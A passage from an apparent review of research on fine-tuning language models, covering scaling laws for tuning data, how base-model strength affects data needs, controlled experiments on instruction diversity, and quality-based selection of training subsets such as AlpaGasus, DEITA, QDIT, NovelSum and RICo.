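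The law also badly mispredicted one case, the 16-billion-parameter model on Chinese translation, especially with adapters. Zhang and colleagues had only four smaller sizes to fit it to, and unstable pretraining had left this model worse than its size would suggest. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) later used a similar power law with model size folded into a constant. This assumes that doubling the data cuts the excess loss by the same fraction at every model size, so the paper adds no evidence on whether that fraction varies with size.

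### A slow start before the power law

The joint law can't hold for very small datasets, because it gives an infinite loss as $D$ approaches zero, while a pretrained model has a finite loss before any tuning. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, studied this range by tuning 30 models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters. They used translation, summarisation and the FLAN instruction data, with dataset sizes from 200 to 1.6 million examples, and repeated each run three times.

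On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the loss fell slowly at first, then faster along a nearly straight line. Their rectified scaling law describes both parts:

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

$D_l$ is the "pre-learned data size", or how much of the task the model has already learned in pretraining. While $D^{\beta}$ is small compared with $D_l$, more examples barely change the loss. Once $D^{\beta}$ is much larger than $D_l$, the formula behaves like an ordinary power law.

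Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, and $D_l$ is 100 for a strong model and 10 for a weak one. Going from 100 to 200 examples cuts the excess loss by 4% for the strong model and 17% for the weak one. Going from 1 million to 2 million cuts it by 27% and 29%. Doubling the data can therefore cut a weaker model's excess loss by a much larger fraction when data is scarce, but by almost the same fraction when data is plentiful. Real models also differ in the other constants, which this example holds fixed, so a strong model doesn't necessarily gain less.

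The slow start is well supported. The rectified law had an average fitting error of 0.007, compared with 0.036 for an older law with the same number of constants. Zhang and colleagues could easily have missed the slow start because their smallest datasets had 8,000 examples for adapters and 100,000 for full tuning.

Lin and colleagues also tried to predict which model would have the lowest loss after training on a full dataset. Model size, performance before tuning and results on a small sample were all unreliable predictors, and some of the rankings they produced were inversely related to the actual results. A model that is ahead after a few hundred examples can therefore fall behind as data is added, and which of two models needs more data can depend on the target loss.

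### Pretraining loss and mathematics

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, looked for a better measure of a base model's strength than parameter count. They tuned LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models on GSM8K and found that accuracy rose roughly linearly as pretraining loss fell. LLaMA-7B had a pretraining loss of 1.80 and scored 35.9% after tuning, while LLaMA-2-7B had a loss of 1.75 and scored 41.6%. LLaMA-13B has nearly twice as many parameters as LLaMA-2-7B, but its loss was only slightly lower, at 1.73, and it scored 43.0%. Yuan and colleagues caution that the losses are only roughly comparable because the models' pretraining text and tokenization differ.

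They then trained on fractions of the GSM8K training set, from 1/32 to the whole set. For each fraction, they tried both three epochs and enough epochs to process as many examples as a full-sized run, and reported the better test score. The table shows those scores and the drop in error rate calculated from them.

| Base model | Untuned, with 8 examples in the prompt | Tuned on 1/8 of the data | Tuned on all the data | Fall in error rate from 1/8 to all | Smallest tested set that reached 35.9% |
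|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 11.0% | 17.9% | 35.9% | 22% | 7,473 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 14.6% | 21.8% | 41.6% | 25% | 7,473 |
| LLaMA-13B | 17.8% | 19.5% | 43.0% | 29% | about 3,700 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 28.7% | 33.4% | 50.0% | 25% | about 1,900 |
| LLaMA-33B | 35.6% | 39.3% | 54.6% | 25% | about 930 |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.9% | 46.0% | 59.3% | 25% | about 470 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 56.8% | 57.8% | 63.2% | 13% | about 470 |

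Weaker models needed more data to reach a fixed score. LLaMA-7B needed the full training set to reach 35.9%, while LLaMA-65B passed that score with a sixteenth of it. But stronger models needed more data to improve on their untuned performance. The untuned LLaMA-65B did so well with worked examples in its prompt that the tuned version scored lower until it had half the training set, about 3,700 examples.

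Yuan and colleagues concluded that better models gain less when the data doubles. Going from an eighth of the data to all of it added 18 points for LLaMA-7B, 13 for LLaMA-65B and only 5 for LLaMA-2-70B. Up to 65 billion parameters, most of this decline could be a ceiling effect, since a stronger model has fewer mistakes left to fix. The error rate fell by a similar proportion, 22% to 29%, for every model except LLaMA-2-70B. That model's error rate fell by only 13%, which a ceiling effect can't explain.

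The number of epochs matters even more. If every run processes as many examples as the full-data run, LLaMA-2-70B rises from 38.9% with an eighth of the data to 63.2% with all of it. This 24-point gain is larger than LLaMA-7B's 18 points, which reverses the conclusion. Much of the benefit of more data in this comparison came from avoiding the damage of repeating about 930 examples 24 times, which had left the large model far worse than its untuned version.

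Yuan and colleagues also added data by having tuned models write many solutions to the training questions. They kept correct solutions that used different calculations, ending with about 110,000 examples from five models. LLaMA-7B rose from 35.9% to 49.1%, LLaMA-33B from 54.6% to 57.9% and LLaMA-65B from 59.3% to 59.7%. The error rate fell by 21%, 7% and 1% respectively, so here the weaker models gained more even relative to their room for improvement. But the added examples contained no new questions, and models with 33 billion parameters or fewer had written all the solutions, so LLaMA-65B may have had little to learn from them.

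The generated solutions narrowed the gap between LLaMA-7B and the longer-trained LLaMA-2-7B from 5.7 points to 2.1. Yuan and colleagues infer that with enough task data, model size matters more than pretraining loss. The narrower gap is weak evidence for this, because the gap between LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B also narrowed, from 7.1 points to 2.3.

### Three model sizes on business tasks

O'Neill and colleagues tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples from each of two of their business datasets, called leasing and security. They trained every combination of model size and data amount for one epoch. Tripling the data lowered validation loss by about 20% on leasing and 8% on security, and these percentages were nearly the same at every model size.

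The equal percentages are close to what the joint law predicts, but the experiment covers only a 3.5-fold range of model sizes and a threefold range of data. The additive formula might fit almost as well over such short ranges. O'Neill and colleagues call the experiment a local check rather than a full scaling law. Models trained on the largest dataset also received three times as many updates as those trained on the smallest.

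All three authors work at Baseten, which built the evaluations with the customers whose tasks it used. The tasks are narrow, and a model refined every training response until it passed an automatic grader, so the data is probably cleaner than most. The team trained only LoRA adapters for this comparison. The percentages may not carry over to full tuning, because additional data helped full tuning much more than LoRA in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The comparison across sizes reports only loss, so it doesn't show whether all three models improved equally at the tasks.

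In separate runs with repeated passes over 5,000 examples, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached a low validation loss early, but its loss then rose faster than that of the 8-billion-parameter models. O'Neill and colleagues think a smaller model exhausts the data sooner. Repetition hurt the largest model most in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, but they measured accuracy rather than validation loss.

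### Improvement over the untuned model

Xu, Samia and Liu (2026), in *DS²-Instruct*, compared untuned models with models tuned on 6,000 machine-written examples for each test. Among Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the improvement on mathematics and graduate-level science questions shrank as model size increased. Xu et al. suggest that larger models can rely more on reasoning abilities they already have. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the examples, so the larger Qwen models may also have had less to learn from it.

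They found a bigger difference between models of similar size. Averaged over seven tests in finance, medicine, science, logic and mathematics, the scores were:

| Base model | Untuned | After tuning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 55.0% | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.3% | 42.8% | 28.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.7% | 37.8% | 28.1 |

Llama and Mistral probably gained so much partly because they learned to answer in the required format. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, untuned Llama scored 12.5% and untuned Mistral 8.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. On GSM8K, untuned Llama scored 12.6%, while Kaur and colleagues reported 50.0% for the closely related Llama-3-8B. Tuning raised Llama's score to 58.3%, which is about 46 points above its own untuned score but only about 8 above the Llama-3-8B score.

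A model that improves a lot over its untuned version won't necessarily gain more than other models from each further doubling of the data. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, formatting errors decreased within the first 100 examples. Xu and colleagues varied the amount of data only for Mistral-7B, so they can't compare the gain per doubling between models.

### Why the answers differ

Equal improvements can look unequal when researchers measure accuracy. Imagine that a problem takes ten steps and a model has to get every step right. Cutting the errors per step by a fifth has quite different effects on three invented models:

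| Errors per step | After cutting them by a fifth | Problems solved before | Problems solved after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 3% | 6% | 4 |
| 10% | 8% | 35% | 43% | 9 |
| 2% | 1.6% | 82% | 85% | 3 |

The middle model gains the most accuracy, even though all three improve by the same proportion. A stronger model can therefore gain more or less accuracy than a weaker one each time the data doubles, depending on where the models start. This would help to explain why O'Neill and colleagues saw almost no effect of size on loss, while Yuan and colleagues' accuracy gains varied so much.

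Raghavendra and colleagues found that larger Llama models gained more points, while Yuan and colleagues' scores show the opposite, even though both studies tested some of the same base models on GSM8K. Between about 930 and 7,500 examples, Raghavendra and colleagues' fitted curves imply gains of about 7 points for Llama-2-7B and 21 for Llama-2-70B. Yuan and colleagues' reported scores give gains of 20 and 5 points. Allowing for the ceiling on scores widens the disagreement. The studies also differed widely when using the full training set. The 7-billion-parameter model scored about 21% in Raghavendra and colleagues' study and 42% in Yuan and colleagues', while the 70-billion-parameter model scored about 82% and 63%.

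The difference must therefore come from how the teams trained or scored the models. On the full dataset, Raghavendra and colleagues' settings work out to about 1,400 updates, while Yuan and colleagues' work out to about 175 at twice the learning rate. Within Yuan and colleagues' results, changing only the number of epochs reversed the pattern. These results don't establish either pattern as a general property of strong or weak models.

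The range of model sizes tested explains part of the conflict. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, more data cut error rates by similar proportions across models of up to 65 billion parameters, but not in LLaMA-2-70B. O'Neill and colleagues could not have seen this exception because they stopped at 14 billion. FLAN tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse on held-out tasks. Zhang and Lin's laws don't cover such cases because they describe loss on the task the model trained on.

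Least is known about whether weaker models need more data before they plateau. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, Mistral-7B was still improving at 6,000 examples. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) reports that AlpacaEval 2.0 scores rose at three model sizes, including the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2, as the number of selected examples increased from 10,000 to 50,000. Neither experiment trained both a weak and a strong model on enough data to compare where they level off. In Kaur and colleagues' chat experiment, the weaker model levelled off first, with LLaMA-2-7B flat from 1,000 examples while LLaMA-3-8B was still improving at 4,000.

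## Controlled experiments on the diversity of instructions

When researchers keep the number of training examples constant, models trained on more varied instructions usually do better, though the size of the benefit depends on the test. Ordinary data-scaling experiments can't isolate this effect because quantity and diversity rise together. A random sample of 100,000 instructions will almost always contain more kinds of request than a sample of 10,000 from the same pool. If a model trained on the larger sample does better, the improvement may come from the extra examples, the greater variety or both.

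*Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) shows how quantity and diversity can increase together. The researchers drew random samples of 10,000 to 500,000 instructions from a pool of about 2 million. As the samples grew, the average amount a model could learn from each instruction hardly changed, but the samples covered more subjects and the tuned models' chat scores rose. The researchers conclude that wider coverage produced most of the improvement. But every run lasted three epochs, so the model trained on the largest sample also received 50 times as many updates as the one trained on the smallest. Separating the effect of diversity from that of quantity requires fixing the total number of examples and varying only the number of kinds of instruction.

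### Rewriting strings of letters

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, did this by replacing natural language with a task in which they could count the instructions exactly. Each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another. The rule ss → tr means "find the first ss and replace it with tr", so it turns "mississippi" into "mitrissippi". The experiment had four steps:

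1. Choose a number of rules and apply each one to many different strings, always producing 1 million examples in total.
2. Train a small GPT-2 model from scratch on these examples, for 50 epochs.
3. Test it on 100,000 examples whose rules were not in the training set.
4. Repeat with a different number of rules.

Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to follow new ones, even though they saw more than 3,300 examples of each, whereas models trained on 1,000 rules or more always did, even when each rule appeared only a handful of times. The paper places this abrupt change at around 400 rules in one place and 500 in others. Longer training can't explain the difference, because every model processed the same number of examples. A likely explanation is that a model can memorise what to do for each rule when there are few, but has to learn to read the rule when there are many.

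The models also needed different kinds of rules. In another test, the researchers trained models only on strings with a regular pattern, such as repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated sequences (abcabc) or mirrored sequences (abccba). A model trained on one pattern scored zero on less regular strings, no matter how many rules it had seen. Combining the first two patterns didn't help, but combining all three did if there were more than 500 rules.

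Real datasets usually contain a few very common kinds of request and many rare ones. To imitate this, Zhang, Wang and Charton divided the million examples unevenly between the rules. Accuracy fell steeply with 1,000 rules once the distribution became too uneven, but the imbalance hardly mattered with 10,000 or 100,000. They suggest that the rare rules contributed so little that the model with 1,000 rules was in effect training on fewer than 500.

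*Only-IF* (2024), a longer follow-up by the same three researchers, describes rules with less than 0.1% of the examples as barely represented. That seems too strict, since 0.1% of a million examples is 1,000, and models trained on 100,000 rules did well with about 10 examples of each. The dominance of a few common rules may have done as much harm as the scarcity of the others.

### How far the threshold carries over

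The threshold of 400 to 500 rules varies even within the string experiments. Zhang, Wang and Charton also tested models on inputs containing the string to be replaced between 1 and 20 times. The table shows accuracy on these inputs for two kinds of training data.

| Number of rules | Training inputs with one occurrence | Training inputs with 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0% | 0% |
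| 500 | 0% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 71% | 94% |

The number of rules a model needed therefore depended on how varied the inputs were and how much the test differed from the training data. There is no reason to expect the same number to apply to requests in English.

The small GPT-2 models also had no pretraining. To test whether a pretrained model behaves the same way, Zhang, Wang and Charton tuned Llama-2-7B on 40,000 examples of a harder task. The model had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters a given number of places through the alphabet. With few distinct instructions, it learned only to return the sentence unchanged when the word was absent, but with more it learned the full operation. At 9,000 instructions, halving the number of examples did harm only when the cut was uneven across instructions.

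Pretrained models can therefore also need many instructions to learn an unfamiliar operation. But most requests to a chat assistant are for forms of text that were already in the model's pretraining data, such as summaries, emails and recipes, so the model may need only a few examples to recognise that it should produce one. The earlier task-count experiments, which used real language tasks, found gradual gains rather than a jump. It is also unclear how to count instructions in ordinary language, since "Summarise this email" and "shorten this email" could be one instruction or two. Zhang, Wang and Charton acknowledge that their artificial task leaves out language and knowledge from pretraining, and that they have no theory to explain the results.

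### Algebra, code and general instructions

*Only-IF* moves towards realistic data in stages. In the first stage, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on 50,000 examples of applying algebraic rules. Given the rule $a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$, for example, the model had to find a matching part of a longer expression, such as $(2x+5)^2 - (3y-6)^2$, and rewrite it. Models trained on more rules were better at applying new ones, even though their training data included fewer examples of each rule.

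They then trained code models on programming examples, replacing some of these with general instructions from Alpaca or with worked reasoning. The scores below are for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, averaged over four programming tests.

| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| 20,000 code | 64.2 |
| 18,000 code, 2,000 general | 67.1 |
| 15,000 code, 5,000 general | 64.5 |
| 75,000 code | 66.4 |
| 74,000 code, 1,000 general | 68.1 |
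| 74,000 code, 500 general, 500 reasoning | 66.8 |

A small amount of general data helped, and a model with 20,000 mixed examples slightly outscored one with 75,000 code examples. However, the differences are small and the tests are noisy. Two of the four tests are stricter versions of the other two and reuse their problems. The last two rows differ in only 500 of 75,000 examples, yet their scores differ by 1.3 points. A second code model, CodeQwen-7B, also gained about 3 points when general and reasoning data replaced a tenth of its code, so chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern.

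The last experiment in *Only-IF* concerns general-purpose models. Zhang, Wang and Charton tuned Mistral-7B on UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, code and logic problems, and in other runs replaced part of it with OpenOrca, which covers a wider range of tasks. The table lists scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, separately from scores on code, mathematics, knowledge and reasoning.

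| Total examples | Examples from OpenOrca in the mixture | IFEval, UltraInteract only | IFEval, mixture | Other tests, UltraInteract only | Other tests, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 25.3 | 43.9 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| 40,000 | 20,000 | 24.0 | 46.3 | 50.3 | 51.0 |
| 60,000 | 20,000 | 22.0 | 46.7 | 50.4 | 49.8 |
| 80,000 | 20,000 | 24.7 | 42.3 | 51.6 | 51.2 |

Variety greatly improved IFEval scores, while quadrupling the UltraInteract data did not. It made little difference on the other tests, where the mixture scored slightly lower with 60,000 or 80,000 examples. Including only 10,000 OpenOrca examples raised those scores by 0.3 to 1.5 points at the three larger sizes. Increasing UltraInteract from 20,000 to 80,000 examples raised them by 4.3 points, more than OpenOrca did at any size. The paper concludes that diversity matters more than quantity for general-purpose models.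 Its results support this for following explicit instructions, but much less for mathematics, code and knowledge.

### Measuring diversity without counting rules

For natural data, researchers need a substitute for a count of rules. One substitute, used by InsTag (2023), is to tag each instruction with the abilities or knowledge it requires. The number of distinct tags in a dataset measures its diversity, and the average number of tags per instruction roughly measures complexity. People can read the tags to see what a dataset lacks, but the count depends on how finely the tagger divides subjects.

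Another approach compares instructions by meaning. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, used the facility-location score, which measures how well a selection covers a larger pool:

$$d(A) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{a \in A} \mathrm{sim}(a, v)$$

Here $V$ is the full pool, $A$ is the selected subset, and $\mathrm{sim}(a,v)$ is the similarity of two instructions. The formula adds up each pool instruction's similarity to the closest instruction in the selection. Suppose a pool has two requests about emails, one about cooking and one about algebra. The two email requests have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. Selecting both email requests gives 1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.2. Selecting one email request and the cooking request gives 1 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.1 = 3.0, because the unselected email request still contributes 0.9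 through its similarity to the selected one.

### QDIT: quality, diversity and the worst responses

Selecting only the highest-quality examples can make a dataset narrower. When Bukharin and colleagues did this with Alpaca, the selection contained a narrower range of requests than a random one. Their method, QDIT, therefore combines the two properties. It adds examples one at a time, always choosing the one with the highest value of

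$$f(a \mid A, \alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,d(a \mid A) + \alpha\,q(a)$$

where $d(a \mid A)$ is the increase in the facility-location score from adding example $a$, and $q(a)$ is a quality score from ChatGPT or from a model trained on human preferences. With $\alpha = 1$ only quality counts, and with $\alpha = 0$ only diversity does. Values of 0.5 to 0.9 usually worked best, and performance dropped significantly at 0.1.

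Bukharin and colleagues selected 1,000 to 10,000 examples from each of five pools and tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. Claude 2 compared the responses with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. The table gives the winning score, which is the share of wins minus the share of losses, plus 1. A score of 1 means wins and losses were equal. The worst tenth are the prompts on which a separate reward model gave the lowest scores.

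| Pool | Average: random | Average: quality only | Average: QDIT | Worst tenth: random | Worst tenth: quality only | Worst tenth: QDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 1.138 | 1.224 | 1.226 | 1.074 | 1.175 | 1.280 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 1.113 | 1.198 | 1.224 | 1.057 | 1.052 | 1.149 |
| Mixed | 0.899 | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.940 | 0.989 | 0.973 |
| Alpaca | 0.929 | 0.920 | 1.026 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.924 |
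| Dolly | 0.640 | 0.710 | 0.739 | 0.632 | 0.681 | 0.742 |

QDIT had better average performance than quality-only selection on all five pools, though the difference on UltraChat was negligible. On the worst tenth of prompts, QDIT did better than quality-only selection on four pools and worse on the mixed pool. Random selection did slightly better than QDIT on the worst tenth when the pool was Alpaca.

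Bukharin and colleagues conclude that diversity mainly improves average and worst-case performance and hardly affects the best case, but this depends on the measure. By the reward model's scores, QDIT improved on quality-only selection by 5.2% on the worst tenth and 1.5% on average, but did about 0.4% worse on the best tenth. By Claude 2's winning scores, the improvement was largest on the best tenth, at 8.0%, compared with 6.3% on the worst tenth and 4.2% on average.

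The benefit may come from having training examples close to the test prompts. One test prompt asked for help with a short video. The QDIT selection included a request about making a short video on nutrition, and the model trained on it gave useful suggestions. The closest example in the quality-only selection was unrelated, and that model only repeated the user's requirements. QDIT's selections contained closer matches to the test prompts on every pool, but Bukharin and colleagues caution that it is hard to attribute the improvement to this alone.

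Their results on quantity are also confounded. Selecting more than 50,000 examples from UltraChat improved the average only marginally and sometimes worsened results on the lowest-scoring prompts. A larger selection had to include examples with lower quality scores, so quality fell as quantity rose.

### NovelSum: distance and density

Facility location has a weakness as a measure, because two selections can cover a pool equally well even if one contains many near-duplicates. Yang and colleagues, who compared eleven existing measures, proposed a twelfth called NovelSum that scores how much each example differs from the rest of the dataset:

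$$\mathrm{NovelSum}(X) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \left(\frac{1}{\pi_i(j)}\right)^{\alpha} \sigma(x_j)^{\beta}\, d(x_i, x_j)$$

The distance between two examples is $d(x_i, x_j)$, and $\pi_i(j)$ is the rank of example $j$ among the neighbours of example $i$, where the nearest has rank 1. The nearest neighbour therefore counts most, and an example that closely resembles another adds little. The factor $\sigma(x_j)$ is larger where the original pool is dense, so the same distance counts for more there. Yang and colleagues included it because a model can learn different things from two mathematics or programming problems that look very similar. They set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.5.

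The performance scores come from two chat tests graded by GPT-4. Each correlation below is the average of an ordinary correlation and a rank correlation, computed across training sets of 10,000 examples.

| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Evenness across clusters of meaning | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Spread within clusters | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |

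The correlations are very high, but nearly half the LLaMA training sets were artificial sets made by copying between 1 and 5,000 distinct examples until there were 10,000. A measure that recognises duplicates will predict that a model trained on 10,000 copies of one example performs poorly, but developers rarely need a measure to rule out such a dataset.

Comparing only the realistic methods for selecting from the same pool is a more useful test. Five such methods, including random selection, have published averages on both models. Across these five, the ordinary correlation between NovelSum and performance works out to about 0.8 on each model, while the correlation for facility location is near zero on LLaMA and about −0.8 on Qwen. Five points are too few for a precise estimate, but NovelSum still tracks performance much better than facility location does.

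NovelSum's settings also matter. On LLaMA, the correlation dropped from 0.97 to 0.76 with $\beta = 1$ and to 0.55 without the extra weight for close neighbours. The Qwen result is therefore a useful check that the formula works on a second model. Yang and colleagues also used NovelSum to select a new set of 10,000 examples for LLaMA. The model trained on this set scored 78.1 on AlpacaEval, compared with 75.5 for random selection and 75.9 for the best existing method, and also scored highest on the other test. This set was not part of the original correlation, so the result supports using the measure within this pool.

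### Coverage and depth

*Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* combines the range of a dataset with how much each example teaches. To measure coverage, its researchers placed the instructions on a two-dimensional map by meaning, divided the map into 500 by 500 cells and counted the cells with more than one instruction. For the depth of example $j$, they used

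$$\mathrm{depth}_j = \frac{\delta_j}{T_j} \times (\text{number of skill labels})$$

where $\delta_j$ is the drop in loss on that example between a base model and a tuned one, and $T_j$ is the length of the response in tokens. Dividing by length keeps long-winded responses from seeming deep. They then ranked each example against others in the same region of the map, because typical losses differ between subjects such as mathematics and creative writing.

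They built 36 training sets of 20,000 examples with different combinations of coverage and depth, and fitted the loss on development data:

$$\log L = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(\text{depth}) + \beta_2 \log(\text{coverage})$$

Both properties were associated with lower loss, and together they explained over 70% of the variation in loss. Every set had the same number of examples, so quantity can't account for this. But the development data was a random fifth of the same pool, so a training set that covered more of the pool was bound to resemble the development data more closely. The experiment also measured depth through reductions in loss, so some relation with loss is unsurprising.

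The researchers then used these measures to select training data. They divided the map into as many cells as they wanted examples and took the deepest example from each. Models of three sizes, all from the Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families, had these scores on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Model size | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 2.72 | 3.08 | 4.35 |
| 3 billion | 6.57 | 7.75 | 8.02 |
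| 7 billion | 11.68 | 13.38 | 13.77 |

Many of the increases are small enough to be noise on a test of 805 questions. The table also has no random selection for comparison at the two smaller model sizes, so it can't show whether choosing for coverage and depth helped those models. In the main experiment, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and LLaMA-3-8B, the method beat random samples of the same size, up to 500,000 examples.

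### Other pools and other base models

Diversity measures are better supported for choosing examples within one pool than for comparing datasets from different sources. Yang and colleagues included one sample each from Alpaca and Dolly, which were outside their main pool, and both had low NovelSum values and low performance. They assumed that average quality was similar across sources, but an OpenAI model generated Alpaca and a company's employees wrote Dolly, so response quality probably differed as well as diversity. The same problem affects LIMA's comparison of Stack Exchange with wikiHow.

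Yang and colleagues also independently tested QDIT's diversity score, without its quality score. Selecting by facility location clearly beat random selection on Qwen, but the difference was very small on LLaMA. The best of the existing methods also changed with the base model. On LLaMA, sampling evenly from clusters did best, narrowly ahead of repeatedly choosing the example farthest from those already selected. On Qwen, choosing the farthest example did best, and sampling evenly from clusters beat only random selection. They calculated distances using each base model's own representation of the text, so the same dataset can have a different diversity score for each model.

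The coverage-and-depth method did transfer to a separate pool of about 650,000 mathematics examples. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 62.2%, 63.6% and 64.9% on competition-style problems after training on 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 selected examples, compared with 56.4%, 59.1% and 58.6% after training on the same numbers of randomly chosen examples. The researchers think that reasoning depends more on depth than on coverage, so diversity may explain little of this gain.

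## Studies that select subsets from large pools by quality

When a pool of training examples contains many bad responses, a model tuned on a well-chosen fraction can beat one tuned on all of it. Early experiments showed this on pools of about 50,000 examples. On pools of a million or more, most automatic selection methods did no better than picking examples at random.

### Why a random sample is the control that matters

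A selection experiment scores every example in a pool, trains a model on the highest-scoring examples and compares it with a model trained on the whole pool. *LIMA*'s comparison of filtered and unfiltered forum answers was a simple version. The result is evidence for the scores only if the selected examples also beat a random sample of the same size, because a smaller set can beat the whole pool however it is chosen. Training on a smaller set usually means fewer updates, and if the pool's responses are worse than what the base model could already write, almost any cut will help.

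*RICo* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares LLaMA-3.1-8B tuned on all 52,002 Alpaca examples with the same model tuned on the 15% that the paper's method ranked highest. The model averaged 37.95 over twelve benchmarks with the full set and 43.37 with the selected 15%. A random 15% scored 40.52, so training on less of Alpaca accounts for 2.57 points of the 5.42-point gain, and choosing the examples accounts for 2.85.

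Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, drew five random sets of 10,000 examples from one pool, and the Llama-3-8B models trained on them had average scores between 51.6 and 54.0. A selection method that is no better than random could therefore look 2 points better if it is compared with a single low-scoring random sample.

### Filtering Alpaca with ChatGPT

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every Alpaca response from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5, about 18% of the pool, and used them to tune LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters under Alpaca's training settings. Training the smaller model took 14 minutes, compared with 80 with the full pool.

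GPT-4 then compared responses to 730 test prompts, with each pair shown in both orders to offset any bias towards the first or second answer. It rated responses from models trained on the filtered data above those from models trained on the whole pool or on a random 9,000 examples. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the model trained on filtered data won 63 comparisons, tied 64 and lost 33.

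Benchmark scores changed much less. Training on the filtered data gave scores less than a point higher than training on the whole pool on three of the four benchmarks, and about 2 points lower on MMLU, the knowledge test, at both model sizes. It still gave higher scores than training on the random sample on all four.

Training on fewer examples helped only because the discarded ones were poor. When Chen, Li and colleagues trained on 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 of the highly rated examples, results improved at each step on all four sets of test prompts. About 6,000 were enough to match the full Alpaca dataset. Lowering the rating threshold to 4.0 admitted 39,000 examples and produced a model only about as good as the one trained on all of Alpaca. Results were still improving when the team ran out of highly rated examples, so the experiment can't show at what point adding more would stop helping.

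### Complexity and length

*What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023) introduced DEITA, a method that scores examples for complexity and quality and also accounts for diversity. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite examples into more complex or better versions and then rate them. They report that their models matched or beat leading open models trained on ten times as many examples. But the rival models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

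Yang, Dong and colleagues later ran both methods on the same pool. They tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on 7,800 Alpaca examples from each method:

| Selection | Instruction following | Knowledge | Reasoning | Average of all 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.1 | 45.2 | 46.9 | 40.5 |
| AlpaGasus | 16.4 | 45.1 | 45.3 | 40.4 |
| DEITA | 15.2 | 45.5 | 45.9 | 40.7 |
| RICo | 25.5 | 46.7 | 47.1 | 43.4 |

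AlpaGasus and DEITA improved instruction following but barely changed the overall average. Even for RICo, more than three quarters of the lead over random selection came from the two instruction-following tests. The comparison comes from the RICo paper, so there was more reason to tune RICo than the other methods.

*Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) tried a much simpler rule, picking the 1,000 examples with the longest responses. When asked in one test prompt to give an inspiring speech as a pirate captain, the model tuned on Alpaca's longest responses wrote a more detailed and vivid speech than models tuned on 1,000 examples chosen by AlpaGasus's ratings or on all 52,000. The researchers also applied the rule to OpenHermes-2.5, a pool of about a million examples. With 1,000 long examples, Mistral-7B scored 6.83 or 6.97 on MT-Bench, a chat test graded from 1 to 10, depending on how the team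 sampled them. This was close to the 7.22 it scored with the whole pool, but still lower.

A response's token count doesn't measure whether it is correct. If selecting by token count works about as well as selecting by ChatGPT's ratings, much of what researchers call quality in selection experiments may be detail, or just a length that judges like. In Kaur and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of the longest responses disappeared after a correction for the judge's preference for length.

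Xia and colleagues found a benefit from long examples on tests with checkable answers, so judges' taste can't be the whole explanation. They grouped the examples in each of two pools by meaning and took long ones from every group. Llama-3-8B averaged 56.2 and 55.5 when trained on these selections, higher than with any of five random draws from either pool. Qwen2-7B, a stronger base model, gained nothing. The 10,000 long examples also contain more tokens than 10,000 random ones, so some of Llama's improvement may come from the quantity of text.

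### A peak at 15% of the pool

RICo scores an example by how much it helps when placed in a prompt. Yang, Dong and colleagues put each candidate before each of 1,020 instructions and measured how much it lowered the model's perplexity on the known responses. Longer prompts tend to lower perplexity even when they contain nonsense, so the team compared each candidate with meaningless text of equal length. To avoid scoring the entire pool this way, they scored a sample and trained a model to recognise other high-scoring examples.

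They then tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on increasing shares of Alpaca, starting with the highest-ranked examples:

| Share of Alpaca | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 520 | 42.91 |
| 5% | 2,600 | 42.09 |
| 10% | 5,200 | 42.08 |
| 15% | 7,800 | 43.37 |
| 20% | 10,400 | 40.66 |
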